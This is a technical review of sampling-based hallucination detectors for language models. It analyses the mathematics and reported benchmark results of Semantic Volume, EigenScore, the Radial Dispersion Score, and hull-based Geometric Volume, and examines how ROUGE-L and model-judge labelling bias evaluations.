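| Second answer | Cosine similarity to the first | Semantic Volume | Mean squared distance from the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1 | −22.3 | 0 |
| Slight rewording | 0.995 | −4.6 | 0.0025 |
| Unrelated meaning | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

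Changing a comma can raise Semantic Volume by almost 18, while completely changing the meaning adds less than 5. The mean squared distance hardly changes with the rewording.

ε should be compared with the smallest eigenvalues of VᵀV, since those are the ones it replaces, but Li and colleagues argue that it is harmless because it is tiny compared with the largest. They also report that exact repeats were rare in their data, which came partly from a Llama model with one billion parameters at temperature 1. A larger model, a lower temperature or a question with a one-word answer would produce more repeats.

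EigenScore, the earlier measure of this type, has a milder form of the same weakness. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, define it as

(1/N) log det(Σ + αI), with α = 0.001,

where Σ again holds the similarities between the N answers. The vectors come from inside the language model, specifically from a middle layer at the last token of each answer, so this is not a black-box method. Although Chen and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix, they don't subtract the centroid of the batch. They subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, which leaves one large eigenvalue even when all the answers are identical.

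In one of their worked cases, the model was asked who has won the most Stanley Cups and gave the same wrong answer, the Detroit Red Wings, ten times. One eigenvalue was 5.23 and the other nine were at the floor of 0.001. The score was −2.63, which matches the formula if the logarithms are to base 10. Ten identical correct answers to another question also scored −2.63.

When asked where in the body iron is best absorbed, the model gave ten answers in seven different wordings, and seven eigenvalues were above the floor. Three of the wordings were "small intestine", "the small intestine" and "in the small intestine". Each eigenvalue at the floor contributes −0.3 to the score, so EigenScore partly counts distinct texts. The logarithm therefore reintroduces some of the problem of different wordings with one meaning, which Chen and colleagues expect embeddings to solve.

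Both papers justify the determinant through differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. For a probability density p it is H = −∫ p log p. If the points follow a normal distribution in d dimensions with covariance matrix C, then

H = ½ log det C + (d/2)(1 + log 2π),

so the log determinant gives the entropy up to a constant. The formula is correct, but a batch of short answers usually looks more like a few piles than a bell curve. Li and colleagues tested for normality by comparing the quantiles of their data with the theoretical ones. The fit reached an R² of at least 0.8 in 71.4% of the answer batches.

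Their proof also has a gap. To get from embeddings of length 1 to the entropy of the original embeddings, it drops the term n log(n/tr C) as a constant, where n is the number of answers and tr C is their total variance. But the total variance differs between questions, so dropping the term can change how the questions are ranked.

Li and colleagues also describe semantic entropy as a special case of their measure, but a simple comparison contradicts this. In the simplified model where embeddings are either identical or perpendicular, a batch of 20 answers split 10 to 10 has a semantic entropy of 0.69, and one split 17 to 1 to 1 to 1 has 0.59, so semantic entropy ranks the first batch as more uncertain. Semantic Volume without PCA gives about −410 and −366, so it ranks the second as more uncertain. Semantic Volume gives much more weight to each new meaning than to the number of answers that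 support it.

### Distance from the centroid

If u_i are the embeddings, all of length 1, and ū is their centroid, the mean squared distance from the centroid is

(1/N) Σ ‖u_i − ū‖² = 1 − ‖ū‖².

The spread also equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. When answers with different meanings have perpendicular vectors, the spread becomes 1 − Σ s_k², where s_k is the share of answers in cluster k. This is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the batch, with replacement, have different meanings.

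In *Distance Is All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) call the mean squared distance EigenEmbed and present it as EigenScore computed with an external encoder. However, it is a different measure. EigenEmbed is the sum of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, whereas EigenScore averages the logarithms of eigenvalues. When a tiny eigenvalue goes to 0, the sum barely changes but the average of logarithms changes a lot. A disadvantage of EigenEmbed therefore may not be a disadvantage of EigenScore.

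Their own measure, the Radial Dispersion Score (RDS), is

RDS = Σ ‖u_i − ū‖₁.

The subscript marks the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences across all coordinates. The Euclidean distance, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that RDS is more sensitive than EigenEmbed when answers form opposing clusters. If half the embeddings point one way and half the opposite way, the centroid is at the origin and EigenEmbed reaches its maximum of 1, while RDS is at least √N. They also prove that RDS is never smaller than EigenEmbed. But RDS is a sum over N answers and EigenEmbed is an average, so the difference mostly reflects the number of answers. Duplicating every answer in a batch doubles RDS and leaves EigenEmbed unchanged, although the disagreement is the same.

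The comparison is fair if both measures are averages and both use Euclidean distance. When the centroid is at the origin, every answer is at distance 1 from it, so the average distance and the average squared distance both reach their maximum of 1. Nguyen and colleagues define a second version of RDS that weights each answer by its probability under the model. The weights sum to 1, so this score is an average. With equal weights, it is RDS/N.

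The rest of the claimed advantage comes from the L1 norm, which depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. The paper's default encoder produces 384 dimensions. If the answers form two opposing clusters along one axis, each answer contributes 1 to RDS. If the clusters lie along a diagonal, where all coordinates have equal size, each answer contributes √384, or about 19.6. The cosine similarities are the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't reflect how much the answers disagree.

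This can even reverse a ranking. Suppose three of four answers are at one point and the fourth is at another, where the two points are perpendicular and lie on coordinate axes. RDS is then 3. If the four answers are instead split 2 to 2 between two perpendicular points, and the pair is rotated 45 degrees from the axes in the same plane, RDS is 2.83. The second batch is split more evenly and has a larger mean squared distance, but RDS ranks it as less uncertain.

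The choice between the L1 and L2 norms probably makes little difference in practice. If the coordinates of the differences are roughly normally distributed, the L1 norm in 384 dimensions is always about 15.6 times the L2 norm, and a constant factor doesn't change the ranking. The two versions performed almost equally in the experiments, with average AUROCs of 0.789 for L1 and 0.782 for L2.

### Area and volume of the hull

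The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around pins. Catak and Kuzlu (2024) measure spread by the area of convex hulls in *Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models Through Convex Hull Analysis*. They embed the answers with BERT, an older language model, and reduce the embeddings to two dimensions by PCA. The DBSCAN algorithm then forms clusters wherever at least three points lie within a set radius of each other, and labels isolated points as noise. The score is the total area of the clusters' hulls.

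This procedure has a serious flaw. If the answers are all far from one another, DBSCAN labels them all as noise and the score is 0, the same as for a batch of identical answers. Moving two clusters further apart also leaves the score unchanged, as Phillips and colleagues note.

Temperature also affects the score in two ways, because Catak and Kuzlu set the radius equal to the sampling temperature. A higher temperature scatters the answers and lets the algorithm join more distant points. For confusing prompts, the average area for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1.25 at temperature 0.25 to 8.93 at temperature 1. Some of that increase may come from the fourfold increase in the radius.

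Phillips and colleagues avoid the clustering and keep 15 dimensions. Their measure, Geometric Volume, is

log(V + ε), with ε around 10⁻¹²,

where V is the volume of a hull around 16 archetypes. Archetypal analysis finds these extreme points. Each archetype z_k must be a weighted average of the answers, and each answer x_i should be as close as possible to a weighted average of the archetypes. In both cases the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. The method minimises

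Σ_i ‖x_i − Σ_k a_ik z_k‖², where z_k = Σ_j b_kj x_j.

It does this in four steps:

1. Choose 16 starting archetypes, for example 16 of the answers.
2. Hold the archetypes fixed and find the weights a_ik that bring each mixture closest to its answer.
3. Hold those weights fixed and adjust the weights b_kj, which moves the archetypes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Phillips and colleagues run 2,000 steps for every batch.

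Each answer adds its squared distance from the hull of the archetypes to the error. This distance is zero for an answer inside the hull, because some mixture of the archetypes reproduces it exactly. Reducing the error therefore pushes the archetypes outwards, but they can't leave the hull of the answers because each archetype is an average of answers. The procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so different starting points may lead to different archetypes.

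The invented answers from the first section lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10 and 10 on a line. With two archetypes, the solution places them at 0 and 10, and the error is zero. The answer at 3 is a mixture of 70% of the first archetype and 30% of the second. With only one archetype, every answer must have the same mixture, and the best choice is the centroid, at about 5.1.

In 15 dimensions, nearly all of 20 scattered points are corners of the hull. Sixteen archetypes can't reproduce all those corners, so the archetypes' hull usually leaves out part of the full volume.

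### Volume as an upper bound on entropy

To justify their measure, Phillips and colleagues prove that the log volume of the hull is an upper bound on differential entropy. Let p be a probability density that is zero outside a shape with volume V. The uniform density on that shape is 1/V. Because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, taking the integral over the region where p is positive gives

∫ p log(1/(pV)) ≤ ∫ p (1/(pV) − 1) = ∫ 1/V − 1 ≤ 0.

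The left-hand side is −∫ p log p − log V, which is H − log V. So H ≤ log V, and the two are equal only when p is uniform over the whole shape.

The theorem is correct, but it gives only an upper bound on entropy, so a small volume guarantees low entropy while a large volume is compatible with entropy that is high or arbitrarily low. Suppose the shape is a line of length 10, with 99% of the probability spread evenly over a stretch of length 0.01 and the other 1% over the rest. The entropy is −4.48, whereas the bound is log 10, or 2.30. Because a detector flags a batch when its volume is large, one odd answer in an otherwise unanimous batch can stretch the hull and cause a false alarm.

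The theorem also requires the answers to come from a continuous distribution that lies entirely inside the hull. The hull is computed from only 20 samples, so the next answer may well fall outside it. Short answers also repeat exactly, so their distribution has no density.

The entropy formula for a normal distribution, which uses the log determinant of the covariance matrix, also gives only an upper bound for other distributions, because the normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance matrix. Unlike the hull, however, the covariance matrix depends on how many answers lie at each point.

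### Batches with fewer than 16 distinct answers

A set of m points spans at most m − 1 dimensions (three points span at most a plane), so a batch needs at least 16 distinct answers to enclose any volume in 15 dimensions. With 15 or fewer, V is 0 and Geometric Volume equals log ε, which is −27.6 for ε = 10⁻¹². The formula therefore gives the same score to a batch with two distinct answers and a batch with 15.

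This can easily happen in the Meitner batch, where five of the 20 answers are the single word "Stockholm". That leaves at most 16 distinct texts, and the volume is 0 if any two of the other 15 answers are identical.

The published formula has no rule for batches whose hull doesn't span every dimension. One solution would be to measure the hull's volume in only the dimensions it spans, and the theorem refers to this lower-dimensional volume. Phillips and colleagues presumably did something like this in one of their tests, because they reduced the archetypes from 16 to 4, and four points can't enclose a volume in more than three dimensions. The reduction hardly changed the results.

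That solution puts scores on different scales, because it compares lengths, areas and volumes in up to 15 dimensions. Two perpendicular answers of length 1 span a line of length √2, whose logarithm is 0.35. Sixteen mutually perpendicular answers of length 1 span a volume of 4/15!, or about 3 × 10⁻¹², whose logarithm is −26.5. A batch with two distinct answers would therefore look far more uncertain than one with 16. The scores are only comparable if every hull has the same number of dimensions.

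Even when a batch encloses a volume, ε can be much larger than that volume. If 16 answers all have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to one another, V is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, roughly 0.3% of ε, and the score is only 0.003 above the floor. Adding ε doesn't change the order of the volumes, so the ranking stays the same. But for 16 wordings of one answer, each at a distance of 0.1 from the others, V is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹, so small that V + ε rounds to ε in standard double-precision arithmetic.

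### One example through all the measures

Suppose a batch has four answers, where answers with the same meaning have the same embedding and the embeddings of different meanings lie on perpendicular coordinate axes. The two middle columns of the table are the most informative because their batches contain the same two meanings and differ only in how the four answers are split between them.

| Measure | All the same | Split 3 to 1 | Split 2 to 2 | All different |
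|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Graph-kernel entropy (EGKE settings) | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Mean squared distance | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Radial Dispersion Score | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| EigenScore formula | −4.83 | −3.18 | −3.11 | 0 |
| Semantic Volume, without PCA | −67.7 | −45.0 | −44.7 | 0 |
| Size of the hull | 0 | 1.41 (length) | 1.41 (length) | 0.33 (volume) |

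For the 3 to 1 split, the centroid is at (0.75, 0.25). The three matching answers each have a squared distance of 0.125 from it, and the fourth has 1.125, so the mean is 0.375. In the L1 norm, the distances are 0.5 for each matching answer and 1.5 for the fourth, which add up to 3. For the 2 to 2 split, the centroid is at (0.5, 0.5), every squared distance is 0.5 and every L1 distance is 1. The values in the EigenScore row come from applying the formula to these vectors without subtracting the average of the coordinates.

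An even split is more uncertain than a 3 to 1 split, and every measure reflects this except the hull, which is a line of length 1.41 in both cases. The difference matters more with 20 answers, because a 19 to 1 split has the same hull as a 10 to 10 split. Semantic entropy is 0.20 for the 19 to 1 split and 0.69 for the 10 to 10 split, and the mean squared distance is 0.095 and 0.5, respectively.

Semantic Volume rises by only 0.3 between the two middle columns, compared with almost 23 when a second meaning first appears. The last column also shows the problem with comparing hulls of different dimensions, as the hull's size drops from 1.41 to 0.33 even though the answers now disagree completely.

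### Computing cost

For all these measures, generating the answers usually takes up most of the computing time. Chen and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds per question to compute EigenScore and adjust the model's internal activations, which they describe as negligible compared with the time needed to sample ten answers. For 5,000 trivia questions, Li and colleagues computed the embeddings in about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor and all the determinants within seconds.

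Entailment tests take more computation than sentence encoding because they compare answers in pairs. Each of the 190 pairs in a batch of 20 needs a test in both directions, so Kernel Language Entropy requires 380 predictions from the entailment model. Semantic entropy can need as many. Doubling the batch roughly quadruples the number. A sentence encoder processes each answer only once, which is the main practical argument for EGKE. The matrix calculations in both kernel methods grow with N³, but 20 answers require only some thousands of operations.

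Once the embeddings exist, the mean squared distance and RDS take a single pass over them. Geometric Volume takes longer because archetypal analysis has to run separately for every batch. With 16 archetypes in 15 dimensions, the hull around them is a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, and its volume takes only one determinant, however many answers the batch contains. Nguyen and colleagues also criticise Geometric Volume for the computation that hulls require. That computation can grow very fast with more points, since a hull around 40 points in 15 dimensions can have 6.7 million faces.

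## How well does the spread of answers detect errors?

The spread of sampled answers detects errors moderately well. On factual questions the AUROC is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, and on short mathematical problems it can exceed 0.9. When answers are short, measuring the distances between them works about as well as counting how many agree. Measuring distances has a clearer advantage on longer answers, but part of that advantage may come from how researchers label answers as correct or wrong.

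### The test

Phillips and colleagues compute the Geometric Volume of the 20 sampled answers to a question and predict that the default answer is wrong if the volume exceeds a threshold. The volume doesn't depend on the default answer, so in the Meitner example it would be the same whether the default answer was "Cambridge" or "Stockholm".

Phillips and colleagues compared Geometric Volume with semantic entropy, Semantic Volume and p(true), which prompts the model for the probability that its answer is correct. They used four models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B) and five datasets. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the models, for four of the datasets: TriviaQA, ScienceQA (multiple-choice science questions), MedicalQA (500 medical questions with long answers) and K-QA (201 questions from real patients). It omits CLAMBER, which tests a different task, the detection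 of ambiguous questions.

| Dataset | Geometric Volume | Semantic entropy | Semantic Volume | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.777 | 0.780 | 0.757 | 0.696 |
| ScienceQA | 0.728 | 0.676 | 0.610 | 0.724 |
| MedicalQA | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.616 | 0.687 |
| K-QA | 0.695 | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.645 |

Geometric Volume had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, asking the model in 5, and semantic entropy in 3. On TriviaQA, Geometric Volume scored 0.767 and semantic entropy 0.753 with GPT-4o mini. With Qwen3-8B, Geometric Volume scored 0.821, semantic entropy 0.842, and asking the model 0.860.

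Across all 16 combinations, Geometric Volume averages 0.714 and semantic entropy averages 0.696. More than half of that gap comes from one combination, GPT-4o mini on K-QA, where semantic entropy scored 0.505, no better than chance, and Geometric Volume scored 0.677.

Only the K-QA results support the abstract's claim of superior results on medical datasets. Geometric Volume was the best method on K-QA for three of the four models. On MedicalQA, it was the best only for GPT-4o mini, where it scored 0.609 and asking the model scored 0.596. That gap is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. With Llama 3.1-8B, Geometric Volume scored 0.672, well below semantic entropy (0.720) and asking the model (0.764).

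K-QA is also small, with only 201 questions. If half of the answers are wrong, an AUROC of about 0.68 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The standard deviations in the paper are mostly smaller, but they come from three runs on the same questions, so they don't include the uncertainty from the small number of questions. Comparing two methods on the same questions reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

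Two research teams got conflicting results for Semantic Volume. Li and colleagues, who proposed it, report an AUROC of 0.797 on TriviaQA for Llama 3.2-1B, against 0.739 for semantic entropy. They also report that Semantic Volume beat every baseline on larger models, including Qwen3-8B. Phillips and colleagues found that it scored below semantic entropy on TriviaQA for all four models they tested, including Qwen3-8B. Both teams drew 20 answers at temperature 1 and used the same labelling rule for TriviaQA, so their results probably differ because of details such as the prompts or the clustering used to compute semantic entropy.

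### How many answers and dimensions are enough?

Phillips and colleagues varied the settings of Geometric Volume on TriviaQA.

| Sampled answers | AUROC | Dimensions kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.705 | 2 | 0.692 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 5 | 0.746 |
| 15 | 0.744 | 10 | 0.752 |
| 20 | 0.752 | 15 | 0.753 |

Going from 5 to 10 answers adds 0.026, and going from 15 to 20 adds only 0.008. Five answers span at most four dimensions, so a smaller batch also has a flatter hull. But 20 answers in five dimensions still reach 0.746, so most of the loss with five answers must come from having fewer samples.

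Phillips and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.753 whether they used 4, 8, 12 or 16 archetypes. This suggests that the detailed shape of the hull carries little information about errors, and that a simpler measure of spread might work as well. Their baselines did not include one such measure, the mean squared distance from the centroid.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their Radial Dispersion Score (RDS) with 5, 10, 20 and 40 answers per question from Falcon3-7B, an open model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score's AUROC was 0.602 with 5 answers, 0.675 with 10 and 20, and 0.665 with 40. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, it was 0.866, 0.947, 0.913 and 0.934, respectively.

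They attribute such declines in the competing methods to noise from improbable answers. That explanation is doubtful, because the extra answers come from the same distribution as the first ten, and adding them should only make the estimate of that distribution's spread more precise. On SVAMP, every method that compares the texts of sampled answers also did worse with 20 answers than with 10, which looks more like chance variation in one experiment. Nguyen and colleagues' main experiments use ten answers, the number at which most methods happened to do best on SVAMP.

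### How much does geometry add to counting?

In those main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets. Averaged over the 16 model-dataset pairs, RDS reached an AUROC of 0.789, or 0.797 when weighted by the model's probabilities. EigenEmbed, the mean squared distance from the centroid, reached 0.776. Vote counting, which scores a batch by the share of answers that differ from the most common one, reached 0.756, and semantic entropy reached 0.697.

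RDS therefore leads vote counting by 0.033. Averaging each dataset separately over the four models shows where the lead comes from.

| Dataset | Vote counting | Mean squared distance | RDS | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.537 | 0.637 | 0.648 | 0.506 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.732 | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.612 |
| Arithmetic | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.868 | 0.848 |
| SVAMP | 0.895 | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.823 |

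GPQA accounts for more than four fifths of it. On the other three datasets, RDS is ahead of vote counting by only 0.007 on average, and the mean squared distance is behind vote counting by the same amount.

This makes sense because the answers to an arithmetic problem are numbers, which either match or don't. Distance adds little here and may mislead, since an encoder won't necessarily place 17 further from 71 than from 18. Free-text answers to GPQA questions rarely match word for word, so nearly every answer gets one vote and the vote count barely differs between questions. Embeddings can still show that some answers are more alike than others.

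Even on GPQA, though, a method that needs only one answer did about as well. The average log probability of the tokens in the model's default answer reached an AUROC of 0.641, against 0.648 for RDS. This method isn't available for black-box models, and it was much weaker on the other datasets.

The large lead over semantic entropy is also less reliable than it looks. Semantic entropy merges different wordings of the same answer, so it should do at least as well as vote counting on SciQ, yet it scored 0.12 lower. Its clustering may have worked badly in this implementation. In Phillips and colleagues' TriviaQA results, semantic entropy and geometry scored almost the same.

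### Labels based on word overlap

The reliability of an AUROC depends on how accurately the answers were labelled as correct or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues labelled the mathematical answers by exact match, but on GPQA and SciQ they counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer was above 0.3. Phillips and colleagues used the same threshold for TriviaQA.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. It divides that sequence's length by the answer's length (precision) and by the reference's length (recall), then takes the harmonic mean. If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1). With the reference "Cambridge", the answer "Lise Meitner died in Cambridge" scores 0.33 and passes, but "Lise Meitner died in Cambridge, England" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination.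 *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.5, so a correct answer to this question passes only if it has at most three words.

Labelling errors that are unrelated to the detector's score make the detector look worse than it is. If a share a of the answers labelled wrong are really correct, and a share b of those labelled correct are really wrong, then

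measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5).

With a and b both at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.80 shows up as 0.74.

Labelling errors that depend on answer length can have the opposite effect. Long answers have more room to vary, so they tend to have a larger spread, and ROUGE-L also marks them as wrong more often. A detector then scores well for flagging long answers, whether or not they are true. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) proves that evaluations are biased whenever the same factor influences both the score and the label, and identifies answer length as such a factor in existing benchmarks.

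*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured the effect on six detectors by labelling the same answers twice, once by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table gives the average AUROC over the question-answering datasets Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD.

| Model and detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 |
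| Llama 3.1-8B, semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Mistral 7B, EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Mistral 7B, semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |

EigenScore, which measures the spread of the model's internal states, beats semantic entropy for both models when ROUGE-L labels the answers, but loses to it when the judge labels them. Its largest drop was on Natural Questions with Mistral, from 0.873 to 0.669. The paper reports this as a 30.4% fall, which is the difference divided by the lower figure, but the fall is 23% of the starting value.

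Answer length explains much of this. The correlation between EigenScore and answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. When the team repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, the measured AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

The team did not test RDS or Geometric Volume, so nobody knows how far these depend on length. The results of Nguyen and colleagues give reason for caution, because geometry clearly beat vote counting only on GPQA, which has ROUGE-L labels. It barely beat vote counting on the two mathematical datasets, where exact matching rules out this bias. Re-testing the GPQA answers with better labels would show how much of the lead is real.

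### Labels from a model judge

Phillips and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers in the medical datasets instead of scoring them by word overlap. But a judge can still penalise long answers if its instructions are unclear. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two criteria a judge might apply. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is wrong if it contains anything the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is wrong only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false claim. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore wrong under the first criterion but not the second.

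One person labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second person labelled 300 of them as a check. The answers came from three open models and covered TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The two labellers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

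ROUGE-L reached only 0.40 to 0.48, even with the threshold that best fitted the human labels. That threshold was between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3. A threshold this low helps long correct answers pass but also lets many wrong ones through.

The instructions given to model judges mattered more than the models' general ability. With a faithfulness-style prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers, and its kappa was 0.02. It rejected 40 when the prompt was about factual correctness, and its kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa hardly changed with the same switch, from 0.69 to 0.71.

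Extra detail was the main cause of the wrongful rejections. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra detail from a set of answers judged by the faithfulness-style prompt, the share of correct answers that were rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

This complicates the re-test with GPT-4o mini. Under its labels, the average length of the sampled answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral when the prompt included worked examples. EigenScore gave 0.75 and 0.69, and semantic entropy 0.77 and 0.73. Models may write more when they are wrong, as *The Illusion of Progress* suggests, or the judge may have marked down some correct answers for their detail, which would give its labels a milder form of the same bias.

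Li and colleagues defend ROUGE-L with their own check, in which people agreed with its labels on 95.1% of 1,000 answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, people confirmed only 40% of the errors that ROUGE-L had flagged. These figures are not comparable, because the 200 answers in the second sample were chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. ROUGE-L probably works well when a model answers in one or two words, and badly when it writes full sentences.

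### Balanced test sets and tuned thresholds

Phillips and colleagues tested on 500 wrong and 500 correct answers to TriviaQA questions, and on 200 of each for ScienceQA. Li and colleagues used 2,500 of each. Balancing wrong and correct answers doesn't bias the AUROC if the researchers choose at random which answers to drop, but it makes a detector look more useful than it would be on a model that is usually right.

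The AUROC for GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA is 0.767. At that AUROC, if the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flags 10% of the correct answers catches about 40% of the wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, the same threshold produces flagged answers of which about 17% are wrong.

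F1 is especially hard to interpret on balanced sets, because a program that flags every answer scores 0.667. On ScienceQA with Qwen3-8B, Semantic Volume had an F1 of 0.666 even though its AUROC, 0.481, was below chance. Geometric Volume had nearly the same F1, 0.667, but an AUROC of 0.672.

Choosing the threshold requires labelled data. Phillips and colleagues choose the threshold with the best F1 on 10% of the questions, and Li and colleagues use 100 labelled examples. For users without labels, Li and colleagues suggest using the median score as the threshold. But this always flags half of the answers, which is only sensible if about half of them are wrong.

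### Benchmark comparisons

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare several kinds of detector on the same answers, and sampling-based methods had mixed results in both. *OpenHalDet* covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets, with five sampled answers per input and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Its main results are for two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC on its question-answering datasets.

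| Detector | Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction classifier | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.660 | 0.625 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| EigenScore | 0.645 | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.598 |
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Asking the model | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.739 |

For all four models, perplexity, which depends on the average log probability of the tokens in a single answer, did at least as well as every method that compares several answers. It also takes much less computation because it needs no extra samples. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better than perplexity in many cases. The best reached 0.74 to 0.82, but they require labelled data or access that commercial providers don't give.

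Sampling did better on some other tasks. On mathematical problems with Qwen3-14B, plain word similarity between the sampled answers reached 0.824, against 0.776 for perplexity. Semantic entropy reached only 0.616 there, and was close to chance for the two Llama models. In OpenHalDet, models are prompted to write out their reasoning on these problems, so two correct solutions may differ in their steps. An entailment model may then put them in separate clusters even if they end with the same number.

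These results may understate how well sampling can detect errors, because they use only five answers. Geometric Volume's score fell by nearly 0.05 when Phillips and colleagues went from 20 answers to 5. OpenHalDet also doesn't include Geometric Volume, Semantic Volume or RDS, so it doesn't directly test spread measured with a sentence encoder.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to judge the answer had the highest AUROC on the pooled answers, at 0.688, followed by a measure of disagreement between five samples, at 0.638. Semantic entropy originally scored 0.473 because it ranked correct answers as slightly more suspect than wrong ones. Cherif therefore reversed its sign, which raised its AUROC to 0.527.

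Cherif treats the reversal as a finding about small models, which may repeat common misconceptions when they are wrong and vary their wording when they are right. But for 600 independent answers, an AUROC of 0.473 is only about one standard error below chance, so it is safer to conclude that semantic entropy didn't detect errors in this test. Semantic entropy also can't vary much with only five answers, since they can form clusters in only seven size patterns, from all alike to all different.

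The pooled figures combine three datasets with very different error rates. The models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions, 74% of Natural Questions and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. On ARC-Challenge the disagreement measure reached 0.932, but that result depends on five wrong answers out of 200.

The error rates also determined how well thresholds carried over when Cherif tuned them on one dataset and applied them to another. Thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA reached an average F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer would have scored about the same, with 0.85 and 0.05.

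### Which models have researchers tested?

The evidence comes mostly from small open models and older commercial ones. Phillips and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenHalDet includes some tests on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Valjakka and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 only to judge other models' answers. No published study appears to have tested how well the spread of a 2026 frontier model's answers detects its errors.

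Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Li and colleagues found that most detectors did slightly worse on answers from larger models. However, when Phillips and colleagues tested Geometric Volume on TriviaQA, it did no worse with GPT-4o mini than with Llama 3.1-8B. A stronger model also makes fewer errors on questions of this kind, so a larger share of flagged answers would be false alarms even if the AUROC stayed the same.

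## How can one answer be scored by its position among the others?

Researchers score a single answer by its average similarity to the rest of the batch, its distance from the centre or its isolation from its neighbours. If any two answers either mean the same thing or have nothing in common, these scores mostly rank answers by how often their meaning occurs, as a vote would. They add information to a vote only when some answers with different meanings are more alike than others. The scores rank answers to the same question only weakly. In ablation tests by Phillips and colleagues, a score combining three such measures ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a correct one only about 56% of the time.

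### Why a batch score cannot pick an answer

Lin, Trivedi and Sun's *Generating with Confidence* (2023) uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to illustrate the difference between a batch-level and an answer-level score. The variance σ² measures uncertainty, while −|y − μ|/σ measures confidence in a particular value y. The variance is the same for every value drawn from the distribution, but the confidence usually differs between values.

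Geometric Volume and the other batch scores give all 20 answers the same number. A wrong answer and a correct answer from the same batch therefore always tie, so the AUROC within a question is exactly 0.5, however well the score separates easy questions from hard ones.

A confidence score can separate right answers from wrong ones well across questions and still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) show this with a thought experiment in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and every answer to an easy question gets a confidence of 0.95 and every answer to a hard question gets 0.05. This confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual rate of correct answers. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions,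 its AUROC over all the answers is 0.95, but any two answers to the same question get the same score.

### Average similarity to the batch

The simplest answer-level score is Degree, which Lin and colleagues take from graph theory. Each answer is a node, and the weight w_jk of the edge between answers j and k is their similarity, from 0 to 1. For m answers,

Degree(j) = (1/m) Σ_k w_jk.

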